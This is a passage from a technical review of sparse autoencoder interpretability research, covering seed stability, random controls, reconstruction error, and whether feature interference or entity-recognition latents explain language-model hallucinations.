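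Latents that differ between seeds aren't necessarily arbitrary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that latents that fail to reappear under a new seed are concentrated in subspaces that do reappear. Similarly, the earlier dictionaries for a and b and for a + b and a − b have no latents in common but span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same pattern in synthetic data with known features, so unstable latents can come from real features. They also found that unstable latents have little effect individually. In the final layer, the combined contribution of a group of latents to a logit may therefore be more reliable than the contribution of any one of them.

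Some of the disagreement may also result from stopping training when the reconstruction looks good, which may be well before the latents settle. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu reports that in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It ended at an average best-match cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times the level for random dictionaries. In layer 21 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, Liu found that agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level for every dictionary size tested. This is one of the few controls run close to the output.

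### Random models and random dictionaries

Another control is to apply an SAE to a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. They had a language model describe each latent from the text that activates it, then scored the description by how well the model could use it to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in other passages. In many settings, the scores for the random versions were close to those for the trained models. The gap was wider for small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores distinguish trained from random one-layer models.

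A transformer with random weights still has structure for an SAE to find. Each token has a fixed embedding, and random layers seem to preserve enough of it for a latent to respond to a particular word. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh noise, the scores fell to near chance.

They also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, while in random models latents mostly kept activating on one or a few tokens. Training therefore changes what the latents represent, especially in later layers, but the average score does not reflect this change. A high score shows only that a language model can predict when latents are active.

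Heap and colleagues note that loss recovered is meaningful only for a trained model, since a random one predicts badly with or without an SAE. Evidence that a late latent improves predictions is therefore harder to dismiss than evidence that it has a recognisable trigger.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used real models and made parts of the SAE random instead. It first tested four types of SAE on synthetic activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Each SAE had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, three types explained about two-thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The ordinary top-k SAE found 99.9% of them, so it was possible to recover the features.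 When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k found 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Top-k SAEs do best here, although Paulo and Belrose found that they agree less across seeds than ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty. Agreement between runs is therefore not a reliable guide to whether an SAE has found the true features, since all the runs could make the same mistake.

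For the tests on real models, Korznikov and colleagues built three handicapped SAEs. One kept its decoder directions at their random starting values, and another did the same with its encoder directions. A third, called soft-frozen, could change its decoder directions but had to keep each at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These are typical results for the soft-frozen version:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
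|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For example, the last measure tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

These results are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they seem, because a soft-frozen direction can end up far from random. It must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees and gain a component of up to 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can still learn a great deal. With a fully random decoder, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the fact-editing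 score to about 0.6. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

Even so, because a random decoder does this well, good scores on these measures don't prove that an SAE has found the model's own directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their experiments stop at layer 19 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, and none of the four measures covers which tokens a latent promotes. A random decoder in the final layer would probably do worse on a test of promoted tokens, because a random direction promotes an arbitrary set of them.

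Mencattini and colleagues raise a further doubt about interpretability scores. They compared pairs of SAEs in which one had fewer active latents, less error, or both, and was worse on neither measure. By their theory, that SAE should tend to be more polysemantic. But among top-k SAEs for Gemma, it had the higher automated interpretability score in 89% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The score isn't necessarily wrong, because the theory limits how monosemantic the best possible SAE can be at a given rate and distortion, but doesn't determine how monosemantic a particular trained SAE is.

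### Splitting the reconstruction error

All these controls concern latents. The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is the other half of the unresolved part, and Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of it one can predict from the activation. They looked for the matrix B that minimises, on average,

‖Bx − e‖²

with a constant offset that the formula leaves out. The linear error is Bx, and the nonlinear error is e − Bx.

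Suppose a dictionary lacks one feature, whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. The error then contains that feature's contribution, which is the activation's component along that direction, so a matrix can extract it exactly from the activation. Missing features should therefore appear in the linear error. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the best matrix predicted 15% to 72% of the error vector's variance, depending on the SAE, and less for larger dictionaries. Engels and colleagues checked that this wasn't simply due to shrinkage, which makes reconstructions too short.

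The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A weighted sum of the activation's entries predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length across most layers. This would be expected if the error were a sum of perpendicular features that are either on or off, because each feature would then add a fixed amount to the squared length. With features of strength 2 and 3, for example, the squared length is 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. The squared length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict this way than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features.

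Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE for the nonlinear part explained 41% of the variance, compared with 46% for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on interpretability. These differences are consistent but small. If the linear part were mostly a sum of sparse features that a larger dictionary would capture, one might expect a new SAE to explain more than 46% of it.

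Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. A full explanation of the output therefore needs to include the nonlinear error.

The nonlinear part of the error e = x − x̂ comes from the SAE's reconstruction x̂, since x is a linear function of itself. Its presence therefore doesn't show that the *model* stores something in a nonlinear form. With the sign reversed, it equals the part of x̂ that no matrix can predict from x, and it arises because the encoder switches latents on and off. The SAE may still be unable to correct for this because of the activations themselves, for example if a feature follows a curve or if many weak signals are present at once. Splitting the error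 into linear and nonlinear parts can't by itself distinguish these cases from a poor dictionary.

Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower search for a better combination of latents. Total error fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed, so the encoder's choice of latents is not the main cause, at least for those dictionaries. They also found that large SAEs reconstruct poorly the same tokens that small ones do, which suggests that something about the activations is responsible. However, all the SAEs in that comparison came from Gemma Scope, so they shared a training method, training text and, according to Paulo and Belrose, a random seed.

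### The last few layers

The most detailed results come from layer 12 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, but Engels and colleagues also measured how well the activation predicts the size of the error at every layer. The figure is low in the first few layers, stays at about 0.8 to 0.95 through most of the model, and drops steeply in the last few. The regularity that makes the error look like a sum of missing features is therefore weaker in the final layers, where it would matter most for explaining the output.

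The drop could mean that the late error contains fewer missing features, but it could also arise because the test works best for features that are either on or off. Near the output, a feature might instead represent how strongly the evidence supports a token, which can take many values. If the feature's strength doubles, its contribution to the squared length quadruples, but its contribution to a weighted sum of the activation's entries only doubles. The late error could therefore consist entirely of ordinary linear features and still fail the test.

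At the last layer, one could check which part of the error matters for a given prediction. Normalisation aside, the error's contribution to the logit of token t splits exactly into two terms:

u_t · e = u_t · Bx + u_t · (e − Bx)

Looking for a missing feature would be worthwhile if the first term accounted for most of the gap between a false answer and the right one, but adding latents for missing features would be less likely to help if the second term did. Until someone measures this in the final layers, the proportions found in the middle layers are only a guess at what they are there.

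### Narrower data and larger dictionaries

If much of the error comes from rare features that a general dictionary has no room for, a dictionary trained on one subject should have less error on that subject. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, at layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries and recovered more of the loss. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and femur injuries. Many of the latents that O'Neill and colleagues list from a Gemma Scope dictionary for the same kind of text are for common words such as "often" and "get".

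The matrix B predicted a smaller share of the remaining error, which fits the idea that the medical SAEs had learned features the general ones lacked. But the nonlinear error was a larger share of the activation's total variance than for Gemma Scope, even though the total error was smaller. For example, suppose a general SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and B predicts 60% of that error. The nonlinear error is then 12% of the total variance. If a medical SAE leaves only 15% unexplained but B predicts 10% of that error, the nonlinear error is 13.5%.

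This experiment favours the medical SAEs somewhat, because it tests them on the kind of text they were trained on. It also doesn't show that their latents are less mixed. A disease and its usual symptoms occur together more often in medical text than in general text, and Mencattini and colleagues' argument implies that this makes an SAE more likely to merge them. Layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one, so the results may not carry over to the last layers.

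The alternative is to keep general data and add latents, but this may run into a limit. Gao and colleagues found that their SAEs' error was best described by

error = c + a × n^(−β)

where n is the number of latents and a, β and c are constants fitted to the data. The second term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, which leaves a floor of c. Gao and colleagues speculate that it reflects parts of the activation with a denser structure than SAE features, such as random noise.

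In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, when the number of active latents was held fixed. The floor they fitted for the total error was higher than the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain in even the largest dictionaries. At the other four layers they report in detail, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, but there were too few SAEs to be sure.

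It is hard to establish by extrapolation that the error has a floor. Suppose the error is 0.20 with 16,000 latents and 0.15 with 256,000. A curve with a floor of 0.10 could fit both points and give an error of 0.125 at 4 million latents, while a curve that falls toward zero could fit the same points and give about 0.113. The two predictions differ by little more than 0.01, even though the curves have different limits.

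Even a well-established error floor would show only that more latents of the same kind, trained in the same way and with the same number active, can't remove the remaining error. Allowing more active latents or using a different kind of dictionary might still reduce it. A floor also wouldn't show whether the remaining error is noise, a dense signal such as the one that controls the model's confidence, or a feature that follows a curve. The model's later layers take the whole activation as input, not a sparse description of it, so they could make precise use of something that no SAE can reconstruct.

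## Whether overlapping features could produce false or incoherent text

The unresolved part of the final layers makes a model harder to study, and overlapping features could also make the model itself work less well. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks behave like noisy versions of much larger networks whose features don't interfere with each other. If that is right, some of the noise might affect the text the model produces.

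The argument is that a feature's direction overlaps slightly with the unembedding rows of unrelated tokens, so the feature raises or lowers their logits by a small amount whenever it is active. When many features are active, these changes sometimes add up in favour of a wrong token. Later layers can filter out such errors when they arise deep inside the model, but few or no layers remain to do so near the output. The model then produces the wrong token, and the text becomes false or incoherent.

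A vocabulary with more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions forces some unembedding rows to overlap, and Bricken and colleagues saw latents with many small weights on unrelated tokens. Nothing after the last layer can cancel those weights, although the last layer could compensate for them in advance. It is less certain that features, and not just tokens, outnumber the dimensions. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even without superposition, so the success of SAEs doesn't settle this. The argument also assumes that the small weights add enough to the logits of unrelated tokens to change the chosen token, and that such changes explain a noticeable share of bad output.

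### How large random interference would be

A rough estimate treats all directions as random. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, that is 1/48, or about 0.02. Suppose one feature points along the unembedding row of the right token, and k unrelated features of the same strength are also active. Their overlaps with that row are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and the typical size of their sum relative to the one feature's signal is

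noise / signal = √(k/n) = √(50/2304) ≈ 0.15

for 50 other features. If the signal is worth 10 logits, interference shifts each token's logit with a standard deviation of about 1.5. The gap between two tokens contains two such shifts, which are roughly independent, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large, or about 2.1. A token that would otherwise lead by 1 logit then loses its lead about 32% of the time. A token that would lead by 5 loses it less than 1% of the time.

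Whether noise erases a lead depends mostly on the lead's size relative to one feature's contribution. If each feature contributes 2 logits instead of 10, even a 1-logit lead is lost less than 1% of the time. Ten logits is a high estimate, since Liu and Deng found median effects of 0.8 to 7.1 logits for token-promoting latents at their strongest activations. The number of active features matters less, since doubling it raises the noise by only 41%.

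Random interference of the estimated size would mostly affect the choice between words that the context already supports. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might put "Canberra" 1 logit ahead of "Sydney" and about 20 ahead of an unrelated word such as "spoon". Interference would often put "Sydney" first, but almost never "spoon", which would need a shift of nearly ten standard deviations. Many of these reversals would be harmless, such as "glass" for "cup", and the harmful ones would look more like hallucinations than nonsense.

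Because feature directions are fixed once training ends, the same combination of active features always produces the same interference. Training penalises combinations that regularly lead to the wrong token, so a model can learn to compensate for common ones, but the training data contains few examples of rare ones. If interference does cause errors, they should be concentrated in text that combines subjects, languages or formats in unusual ways.

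### Why a trained model may do better or worse

Training can arrange features so that the worst overlaps seldom cause interference. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, only one of two overlapping features is present, and the model has to avoid inferring the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the model has to distinguish this from one feature at double strength. If two independent features each occur on 1% of tokens, exactly one of them is present on about 2% of tokens and both on only 0.01%. Toy models learn to overlap features that rarely occur together rather than features that often do. A model arranged like this would have less interference among its active features than the random estimate implies.

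*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which features that occur together overlap so that each strengthens the reading of the other. This produces clusters of features with related meanings, like those in real language models. The overlap helps when all the features that usually occur together are present, but it could cause errors when one is absent. If the features for Australia and Sydney reinforce each other because the two words often appear together, the overlap will favour Sydney, the wrong answer, when the model is asked for Australia's capital.

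*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) likewise argues that overlaps tend to follow meaning, so a feature's side effects have a pattern. A trained model might then make fewer errors through interference than a random one, but a larger share of those errors would be plausible. Interference also becomes hard to distinguish from knowledge. An overlap that links Australia to Sydney is useful in most texts, and one could just as well call it a learned association.

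### Steering along unrelated features

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, tested whether overlap allows one feature to change the output associated with another. They used SAE latents from two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, and measured interference between two latents by the cosine between their decoder directions. To find pairs with unrelated meanings, they had a language model describe each latent and compared embeddings of the descriptions. They then pushed the model's activation along one latent's direction and measured whether the next-token probabilities moved towards the tokens of the other latent, the target. They sampled 180 targets in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2 Small.

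The latents overlapped much more than random directions would. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 14.5% of pairs of latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.1, compared with about 1% of pairs of random directions in the model's 512 dimensions. Some of this overlap may come from the SAE, since latents that mix the same features will point in similar directions.

Steering along an unrelated latent shifted the output towards the target, and the shift was larger for pairs with more overlap. This held after Gong and colleagues controlled for how similar the latents' descriptions were. In one example from Pythia-70M, the text was "In the next week, we will go to" and the target was a latent for places. Steering along a latent for surnames raised the probability of "Berlin" by 2.5 percentage points and of "London" by 1.2.

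Another example shows a weakness in the main measure. The prompt was "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly", and the target was a latent for sadness. Steering GPT-2 Small along a latent for good or bad outcomes raised "grateful" by 5.1 points and lowered "bad" by 4.7. The measure scores tokens by how similar their embeddings are to those of the target's tokens, so a word for the opposite emotion can probably count as a success. A stricter measure, the total probability of the target's own tokens, also rose with overlap.

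Some of the pairs are related after all. Two language models checked 459,229 pairs with high overlap and dissimilar descriptions, and at least one model found a plausible link in 27.7% of them. For example, one pair joins playing cards with economics papers by an author named Card. In a separate test, one of the models had to choose the more closely related of two pairs whose descriptions were about equally similar. It chose the pair with more overlap 64.3% of the time. In a summary for the ICLR conference, Gong and colleagues state that superposition "is NOT random", which agrees with the evidence that overlaps often follow meaning.

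They also looked for the same patterns in larger models, this time by changing the prompt instead of the activations. They counted how often tokens of a given type, such as place names, rose into the 30 most likely. The first figure in each cell is for prompts based on high-overlap latents from the small models, and the second is for a random baseline:

| Type of token | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
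|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 20.8% / 18.2% | 12.7% / 10.7% | 28.2% / 24.5% |
| Science | 20.1% / 17.9% | 20.4% / 20.2% | 48.2% / 42.2% |
| Colours | 22.0% / 21.0% | 13.6% / 15.7% | 19.1% / 18.4% |
| Times | 25.6% / 26.0% | 25.1% / 23.6% | 36.9% / 37.7% |

Across all eight token types and three models, the high-overlap prompts did significantly better than the baseline in 15 of 24 cases, by 1.3 to 6 percentage points. In the two small models themselves, they did worse in 7 of 16 cases. Some overlap patterns therefore seem to be shared between models, but their effect on the output is small and uneven.

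Direct steering had larger effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised "Switzerland" by 16 points in a sentence about holidays. However, these steering vectors came from gradients rather than decoder directions. In the small models, the effect of such vectors hardly depended on how much the latents overlapped. Steering can therefore change the model's output, but these results are weak evidence that overlap is the reason. At a quarter of their original strength, 149 of 174 such vectors lowered Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The average reduction was 2.77%, from a baseline of 77.2%.

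None of this shows that interference causes ordinary hallucinations. Gong and colleagues chose which direction to push in, tried a range of strengths for each sentence and kept the best result, whereas in normal use nobody selects the interference for its effect. Their averages also cover all layers, so they are weak evidence about the last few. The test sentences have no correct answer, so a completion about planning a trip to Berlin isn't false.

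Another experiment, on individual neurons, suggests that polysemantic units may have less influence at normal activations. Some neurons in the two small models had strong connections to more than 500 groups of latents. Amplifying these neurons by a factor of up to 20 changed the output far more than amplifying other neurons, but switching them off changed it less than switching off neurons with fewer connections.

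### Whether the uninterpreted part does harm

The earlier substitution tests found that deleting the reconstruction error usually makes a model's predictions worse. Much of the error is therefore information that the model uses, rather than noise that corrupts the output, even though people can't interpret it.

But those tests report averages, which can hide rare harm. If the error lowered the loss by 0.05 on 99% of tokens and raised it by 2 on the remaining 1%, it would still lower the average loss by about 0.03. The substitution tests therefore show that the uninterpreted part isn't generally harmful, but it could still contribute to rare false statements.

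Deleting features can also cause a model to produce falsehoods. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports an attempt to change when a model declines to answer by ablating 200 selected latents, about 0.3% of the dictionary. This had a much larger effect than ablating 200 random latents, but it also made the answers less accurate. When another language model checked them, the share of wrong answers about entities the model knew had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to 0%. A change in the hallucination rate after an ablation therefore doesn't show that the deleted latents caused or prevented hallucinations in normal operation, because the ablation may have put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself.

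### Other causes of incoherent text

"The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a hallucination because it is fluent but false. "The capital of Australia is spoon of the" is incoherent, so it can hardly be called true or false. The two failures need separate explanations, and some explanations of incoherence don't depend on overlapping features.

Sampling can produce incoherent text, because a program that samples from the full distribution gives every token some chance. If 250,000 unrelated tokens each have a logit 20 below that of the most likely token, each is about 500 million times less likely than that token, but together they have a probability of about 0.05%. Over a reply of 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one of them is about 22%. A single odd word can also make the rest of the reply go wrong, because the model has to continue from it. Many programs avoid this by sampling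 only from the most likely tokens.

Interference could make sampling errors more common without ever putting a nonsensical token first. A token whose logit rises by 1.5 gains more probability than it loses when the logit falls by 1.5, because of the exponential in the softmax. For random shifts with a standard deviation of σ, the combined weight of many unlikely tokens grows on average by a factor of

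e^(σ²/2)

which is about 3 for the value of 1.5 estimated earlier. The chance of an unrelated word somewhere in the reply would rise from 22% to about 53%. A well-trained model should have less of this problem, since training penalises probability wasted on unlikely tokens. The contribution of sampling is also easy to check, because a program that always picks the most likely token removes it completely.

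Under-trained tokens, often called glitch tokens, are another cause of false or incoherent text. A tokenizer's vocabulary can contain strings that almost never occur in the model's training data, so the model never learns how to use them. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents automatic methods for finding these tokens and describes how including them in the input can lead to hallucinated or garbled output.

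Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of glitch tokens in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models and classed 14.88% as glitch tokens on average. A token qualifies if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. This definition is broad, since a model that miscounts the letters in a word may still use the word correctly. But some failures affect meaning. When asked about "fortawesome", a single token, one model described a game about building forts. With a space after "fort", it correctly described a library of icons.

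Tang and colleagues repair a glitch token by replacing it in the input with other tokens that spell the same text, leaving the model unchanged. This fixed 85.1% of the glitch tokens, so most of these failures come from how the model processes a particular token and not from a general inability to keep features apart at the output. The error occurs in the model itself, whether or not an observer can interpret its latents. The "fortawesome" answer also shows that the same cause can produce false or incoherent text, since the description of the game was fluent but wrong.

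### Comparing correct and false answers

The most direct evidence would come from comparing reconstruction error in the final layers on correct and hallucinated answers. A search found no studies that do this, but it didn't cover work on attribution graphs, whose error nodes could provide a similar comparison. Several studies compare the activity of latents or neurons instead.

*HalluSAE* (2026) uses 100 latents to detect hallucinations, with labels such as "numerical shift" and "entity confusion". Each label describes the examples on which a latent is active, so the label "entity confusion" doesn't show that the model mixed up two overlapping features.

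Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, examined whether latents that predict errors also cause them. They gave the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3 multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, in several formats and with the options in different orders. They searched two depths in each model, the later about 85% of the way through, for latents whose activity predicted wrong answers. After excluding latents that seemed to track the format or topic, they changed the rest one at a time and measured the gap between the correct option's logit and the highest logit among the wrong options.

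Changing the selected latents at the question or the options moved this gap more than changing random active latents did, and corrected more wrong answers, but few answers changed. A latent that favoured the correct answer in one format could also favour a wrong one in another. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the latents reflect competition between answers in a particular context, not a general mechanism for errors. Interference would make the effects depend on context in this way, but so would a preference for the option labelled A.

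They also adapted the HalluSAE method and found that 95.5% of the latents it relied on failed their screening for format and topic. This result is less damning than it sounds, because a latent fails if it scores above the 80th percentile on any of four kinds of contamination. If the four scores were independent, 59% of all latents would fail.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, studied error separately from uncertainty. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty by the entropy over the four options. Using confident correct answers as the baseline, they looked for latents that were more active on confident wrong answers and for latents that were more active on uncertain correct answers.

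Deleting latents linked only to wrong answers had almost no effect on accuracy. Of the 137 that Patel and colleagues tested in Llama, 68% left accuracy practically unchanged when deleted, and the average change was −0.03%. This counts against the idea that activity associated with errors generally causes them, at least for one latent at a time. But the group is poorly defined, because only 7.5% of its latents in Llama remained in it when the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead of comparing those with the highest and lowest entropy.

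Latents linked only to uncertainty mattered much more near the output. Deleting just one such latent in Llama's last layer lowered accuracy by 10.2%. This again shows that a signal that appears when a model is uncertain can be necessary for its performance, like the signals that control entropy.

A third group of latents, linked to both errors and uncertainty, seemed to do some harm. Deleting 55 of them from Llama raised accuracy on new questions by 1.1 percentage points, or about 77 questions out of 7,021, while deleting a matched set of random latents had almost no effect. In Gemma the gain was 0.2 points, or about 14 questions. Patel and colleagues had chosen the latents partly because deleting each one alone didn't reduce accuracy, though they chose them using separate questions. The latents could equally represent interference or a misleading cue the model learned in training. The experiment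 didn't test whether they were polysemantic.

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, suggest a possible link between confusing input and interference. When they shuffled the words of a text, the number of active latents in Pythia-160M rose, by up to 81 on average at layer 9 of 12. More active features would mean more noise. If 81 features of the same strength were added to the 50 in the earlier estimate, the noise would grow from 0.15 to 0.24 of the signal, and a token leading by 5 logits would lose its lead about 7% of the time instead of less than 1%.

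Their test on hallucinations, however, is evidence against a role for the final layers. They had Gemma 2B summarise 1,006 articles, used another model to score how far each summary departed from its article, and tried to predict the scores from the latents active on the article. Latents at layer 11 explained about 27% of the variance in the scores, but those at layer 18, the last they tested, predicted no better than chance. This doesn't rule out interference at the output, because they looked at latents active while the model read the article, not when it wrote a false word.

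Suresh and colleagues also deleted ten of the layer 11 latents. Among the quarter of summaries with the highest hallucination scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, since almost any change to the worst summaries is likely to improve the average.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) compares neuron activity on correct and hallucinated medical answers, using a simple linear classifier to find the neurons and layers that best separate the two. Neurons are often polysemantic, but that may not be why some of them predict hallucinations, so this comparison doesn't test the interference hypothesis either.

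### An experiment that would decide the matter

A better test would use an SAE on the last layer and short factual questions with one correct answer and no under-trained tokens. The model would always output its most likely token, to exclude sampling errors. The test would take its measurements at the first token that makes an answer false, which *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) separates from the tokens that follow it. Once a model has wrongly named Sydney as Australia's capital, a remark about the harbour follows naturally, so the later tokens reveal little about the original mistake.

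The false and correct answers would need to be similar in other ways, especially in how uncertain the model was. In *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), the average entropy of DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 questions was 1.567 when it answered wrongly and 0.844 when it answered correctly. If reconstruction error grows with uncertainty, it will be larger on false answers even if it causes none of them. The answers would also need to be similar in topic and format. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) attributes most of the performance of a leading detector to spurious correlations.

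The attribution method described earlier can then split the false answer's lead into its sources. Let g be the unembedding row of the strongest false answer minus that of the correct one. With the normalisation scale fixed at its value from the actual run, the false answer's lead over the correct one is

b_d · g + Σ_related f_i (d_i · g) + Σ_unrelated f_i (d_i · g) + e · g

where the first sum covers latents relevant to the question and the second covers all other active latents. The second sum is the interference that the dictionary can identify. The error term may include further interference as well as features that the dictionary lacks.

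Every term should tilt somewhat towards the false answer, because the comparison selects cases where the false answer won. If the error term accounts for 10% of the variation in the lead over all questions, and varies independently of the other terms, it should account for about 10% of the difference between false and correct answers. Only a clearly larger share would suggest that the error plays a special part in hallucinations. About 400 answers of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

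Even a large share could come from a clear feature for a false belief instead of interference. Asking each question after many different irrelevant passages could help distinguish the two, because the passages would change which unrelated features are active but not what the model knows about Australia. If overlap causes mistakes, the sum over unrelated latents should predict which passages make the model switch from "Canberra" to "Sydney", and removing that sum should switch the answer back. If the model gives the same false answer after every passage, the cause is more likely something it has learned.

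## Hallucinations traced to identifiable features and to training

Interference is only one possible cause of hallucinations. On a rival account, some hallucinations come from features that people can name, often in the middle layers of the model, and others come from what training rewards. Many hallucinations would then not depend on anything that sparse autoencoders leave unresolved.

If the fact needed to answer a question never reaches the last token position, the final layers may be working as they should, since they can only turn what did reach it into a fluent answer.

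### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that separate names a model has learned facts about from names it hasn't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. The labels are approximate, since a model can guess a fact it never learned or fail to recall one it did.

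They then recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name. The score of an unknown-entity latent is

s = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

so a latent active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.7. For known-entity latents the subtraction runs the other way. To find latents that work for every type of entity, they took each latent's lowest score across the four types and chose the latent for which this was highest. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens, which rules out all dense latents.

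The unknown-entity latent they chose in Gemma 2 2B is active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The known-entity latent is active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". They also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ends. Unknown-entity latents were active on these titles more often, and known-entity latents less often. The scores peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off, so the distinction is available about a third of the way through the model.

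The chat version of the model declines some questions about unknown entities. Steering it by raising the unknown-entity latent made it decline almost all of them. Raising the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer. When asked when Wilson Brown was born, the unaltered model replied that it had no access to such information, but with the known-entity latent raised, it answered August 1, 1994. Raising the unknown-entity latent also made the model decline to say where LeBron James, a known entity, was born.

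These pushes were about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Ferrando and colleagues compared them with pushes of the same strength along ten random latents, but a removal test is more informative about how the model normally works. They altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals still fell sharply, although this change adds nothing to the activations. The additional answers were probably mostly false, because the model had got every tested fact about these entities wrong. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

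The latents seem to act through attention. In Gemma 2 2B, certain heads in layers 18 and 20 copy facts from a name to the last position, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention even to a known name, and raising the known-entity latent increased it. The latents can therefore change what information reaches the final layers.

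Ferrando and colleagues also found a latent closer to the output that predicts errors, in layer 13 of the 18-layer chat model Gemma 2B. It is active on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It is more active on a random wrong answer than on a random correct one about 73% of the time (an AUC of 0.73), compared with 50% for guessing. The test excluded refusals, so in many of these cases the model answered despite some internal sign of uncertainty.

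### A refusal that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They report that a "can't answer" response is active by default and that known-entity features suppress it. They suspect that many hallucinations occur when these features suppress the response by mistake.

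A simplified calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose that refusing starts 4 logits ahead of answering, and that each unit of known-entity activation reduces that lead by 2. A famous name with an activation of 5 puts answering 6 logits ahead, while a name with no activation leaves refusing 4 ahead. A half-familiar name with an activation of 2.5 puts answering 1 logit ahead, so the model answers about 73% of the time, whether or not it knows the particular fact.

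For example, a user might ask for a paper by a researcher whose name appears often in the training data but whose publications rarely do. The familiar name could suppress the model's refusal, and the model might then give the title of a famous paper in the same field by someone else.

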